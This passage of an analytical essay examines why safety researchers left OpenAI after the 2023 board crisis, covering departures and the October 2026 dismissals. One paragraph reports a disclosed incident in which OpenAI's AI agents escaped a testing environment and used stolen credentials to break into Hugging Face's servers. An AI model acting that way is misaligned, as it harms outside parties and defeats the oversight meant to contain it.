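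Exits can also spread from person to person. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Understanding how employee turnover unfolds* summarises an analysis by Jenna Pieper and her colleagues of 239 departures of general managers at an American retailer. Employees discussed what the departure meant for them, and the group's mood could become self-sustaining. The resulting resignations sometimes came after a delay that could have led the company to think all was well. In ASU News' *ASU experts study how firms can keep workers from following departing CEOs* (2016), management professors Peter Hom and Wei Shen argue that close ties to colleagues and to the company discourage people from leaving when a leader goes. On a small team, every resignation removes some of those ties for everyone else.

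The superalignment team lost both its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, within days, and Schulman left soon after. Some of the people who left that summer may well have gone because Leike did, and would have stayed if he had stayed. In that case, their exits trace back to his reasons for leaving, and he mainly blamed the company's priorities. Where people left because Sutskever did, their exits trace back to the board crisis, but more because they lost a leader they valued than because the crisis broke their trust.

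These findings apply only partly to OpenAI because they come from hotel and shop managers, while Sutskever was an executive who also led a team. Li and colleagues distinguish mid-level managers from executives, whose exits attract publicity and can upset a company's strategy. Sutskever's departure is also hard to date, because he largely stopped working in November 2023 but did not resign until the following May. The findings also conflict on some points. Li and colleagues found that turnover trended upwards after the company promoted a replacement from within, while the Nebraska summary suggests that internal promotion might reduce it. It is reasonable to assume that losing a respected leader made OpenAI's researchers more likely to leave, but a study of a hotel chain is not a sound basis for estimating the size or timing of that effect.

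### Where people went

Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic. This fits either explanation, because Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI questioning both its caution and Altman's honesty. Brundage and Ngo chose independent work, which suits people who wanted more freedom to publish or were unsure whether a job at OpenAI did any good.

Lilian Weng's next job is a little more informative. She joined Thinking Machines, the company Murati founded, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Murati had been involved in refusing compute to the superalignment team, so Weng's move is easier to explain if she trusted Murati more than Altman than if her main grievance was how OpenAI treated safety research. She may also just have liked the job.

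Recruitment by rivals is a possible confounder, because a researcher with a generous offer may leave without any grievance. *Understanding voluntary turnover* (2008) found that job satisfaction mattered less in exits set off by unsolicited offers. Commercial change is another possible confounder, since it could drive out researchers with no particular interest in safety, such as Jerry Tworek. TechBriefly (2026) reported that Tworek, who led work on OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, left in January 2026 for "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

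### Whether the exits stopped

Safety departures continued into 2026. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, left about a year after Brundage and joined Anthropic. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team after 16 months and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. He resigned that July.

Four days later, news came that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving too. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 and succeeded Weng in 2024, so he had stayed for more than two and a half years after the crisis. OpenAI had just put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice-president responsible for both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. The Next Web also reports critics' view that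 a safety team inside the research division has less power to delay a product. Gizmodo joked about the high turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders, but conceded that there was no direct evidence that the company had cut back its safety procedures to release products faster.

This long run of exits fits the substance explanation better, because OpenAI was still arguing in 2026, more than two years after the crisis, about how much say safety staff should have and how quickly it should release models. But the support is modest. Heidecke left after a reorganisation, and repeated reorganisations will also drive out the people who ran the old structure. Neither he nor Vallone is on record as having left in protest.

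### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident disclosed in July. In that incident, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had let METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether people could lose control of AI, examine its records, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

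OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It did not say what the violations were.

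The three gave their accounts in posts on X and in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, published on 8 October. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports Korbak's account that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Korbak said the only reason OpenAI gave him, verbally, was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he was told that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any company secrets and called the stated reasons a pretext.

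OpenAI told Wang, by contrast, that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. According to the letter, she later clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also deny being the source of a September article in The Information about model designs that would be harder to monitor. They say the leak damaged their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to such designs.

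Both sides agree that Korbak and Balesni had talked a good deal to outsiders and that Wang had opened a message in an executive's inbox. They disagree about whether the rules allowed this. The letter says OpenAI was writing policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", which makes an honest misunderstanding plausible and weakens the company's claim that the policies were clear, at least for that work. OpenAI may have had further evidence that it did not want to publish about former employees. An outsider cannot tell who is right from what both sides have disclosed.

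Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025, Balesni was helping to found another research organisation in 2023, and Korbak came after a period at Anthropic, so apparently none of them was on OpenAI's staff when the board removed Altman. Yet their case resembles Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024, which also involved a dispute over what staff could share with outsiders. The case is not direct evidence of why people resign, but if OpenAI could come into conflict with safety staff in this way nearly three years after the crisis, it could have done so in 2024 without any wish to punish Sutskever's friends.

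In the letter, the three also wrote that before they lost their jobs, they had been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that this was part of what made OpenAI special. They had good reason to stress the contrast with what came after, but their account suggests that the crisis had not left a permanent distrust that every new safety researcher picked up on arrival.

### How much a statement about trust can show

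The phrase "I lost trust in leadership" is weaker evidence for the trust explanation than it sounds, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose 200 researchers have resigned, 100 mainly because a crisis broke their trust and 100 mainly because they disagreed about safety. Of those who left over the crisis, 80 say they lost trust in the leadership. So do 60 of those who left over safety, because people who think their employer is reckless tend to say the same thing. In total, 140 people make the statement, and 80 of them left over the crisis. Hearing a researcher make it therefore raises the estimated chance that they left over the crisis from 50 to 57 per cent.

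Dated evidence would distinguish the two explanations much better. Suppose a researcher has a message from September 2023 saying she expects to stay for years, and another from December saying she is looking for a job because of what happened to the directors. If 30 of 100 people who left over the crisis had similar messages, and only 5 of 100 who left over safety, the chance that she left over the crisis would be 30 in 35, or 86 per cent. A job application sent before November 2023 would make the crisis a less likely cause. If 5 of the first group and 20 of the second had sent one, the chance would be 20 per cent.

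The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two numbers, which is only 80 to 60 for the statement about trust. Five such statements, if independent, would raise the chance that the crisis was a common cause of the departures from 50 to about 81 per cent. But OpenAI's safety researchers worked together, talked to one another and read one another's posts, so five statements from them would raise it much less.

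Kokotajlo said in his interview that he was already thinking of leaving before the crisis, which favours the substance explanation, and that the crisis "sealed the deal", which favours the trust explanation. The two remarks roughly cancel out as evidence about his main reason, but they give separate times for his doubts and his decision, which his earlier statement about gradually losing trust did not. The number of safety researchers who resigned in 2022 and 2023 would help with the wider question by showing whether the rate rose after the crisis.

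### If the directors had not acted

An event can determine when someone resigns without being the reason they resign. One test is whether the person would still have been in the job a year later if the event had not happened. Sutskever's exit may have prompted Leike to resign when he did, but Leike had disagreed with the company's priorities for years and would probably have left over something else. Campbell left because her team was closed, and the closure also determined when she left.

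If the directors had left Altman alone in November 2023, Sutskever would probably have stayed longer. Kokotajlo might have hesitated for some more months, though he told Goldman that in retrospect he should have left before the crisis. Most of what he objected to would still have been there. But he had the impression that Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since the crisis, so it may have given him another reason to leave as well as affecting when he left. Saunders and Krueger complained of things that did not depend on the crisis. Fewer people would probably have left in the summer of 2024, since at least one of the superalignment team's two leaders would still have been there.

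A counterfactual with no board crisis requires assuming that the directors would have gone on tolerating a chief executive they did not believe. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for a year, and the independent directors had their own doubts. If they had held back in November, they might well have tried in 2024, perhaps with better evidence and a lawyer's advice on how to do it.

### If Sutskever had gone back to work

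In the other counterfactual, the directors remove Altman, he returns and they lose their seats, as happened, but Sutskever goes back to work in December and runs his team as before. This scenario damages confidence in the board just as much and removes only the effects of Sutskever's absence.

Kokotajlo, Krueger and Campbell would hardly have been affected, since they worked outside the superalignment team and their complaints did not concern Sutskever. With Sutskever still in place, the team would have had its best-known advocate in the budget discussions of early 2024, and Leike would not have had to make its case alone. If many of its members would then have stayed, the crisis led to their departures mainly by taking Sutskever away from the team, and less by breaking trust. His presence might not have helped much, though, because the team was short of compute even when he was most influential.

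A full return might not have restored Sutskever's influence. He had accused Altman of lying and had written a separate memo accusing Brockman of misconduct, and both were running the company again. They could have let him lead his team but listened to him much less than before.
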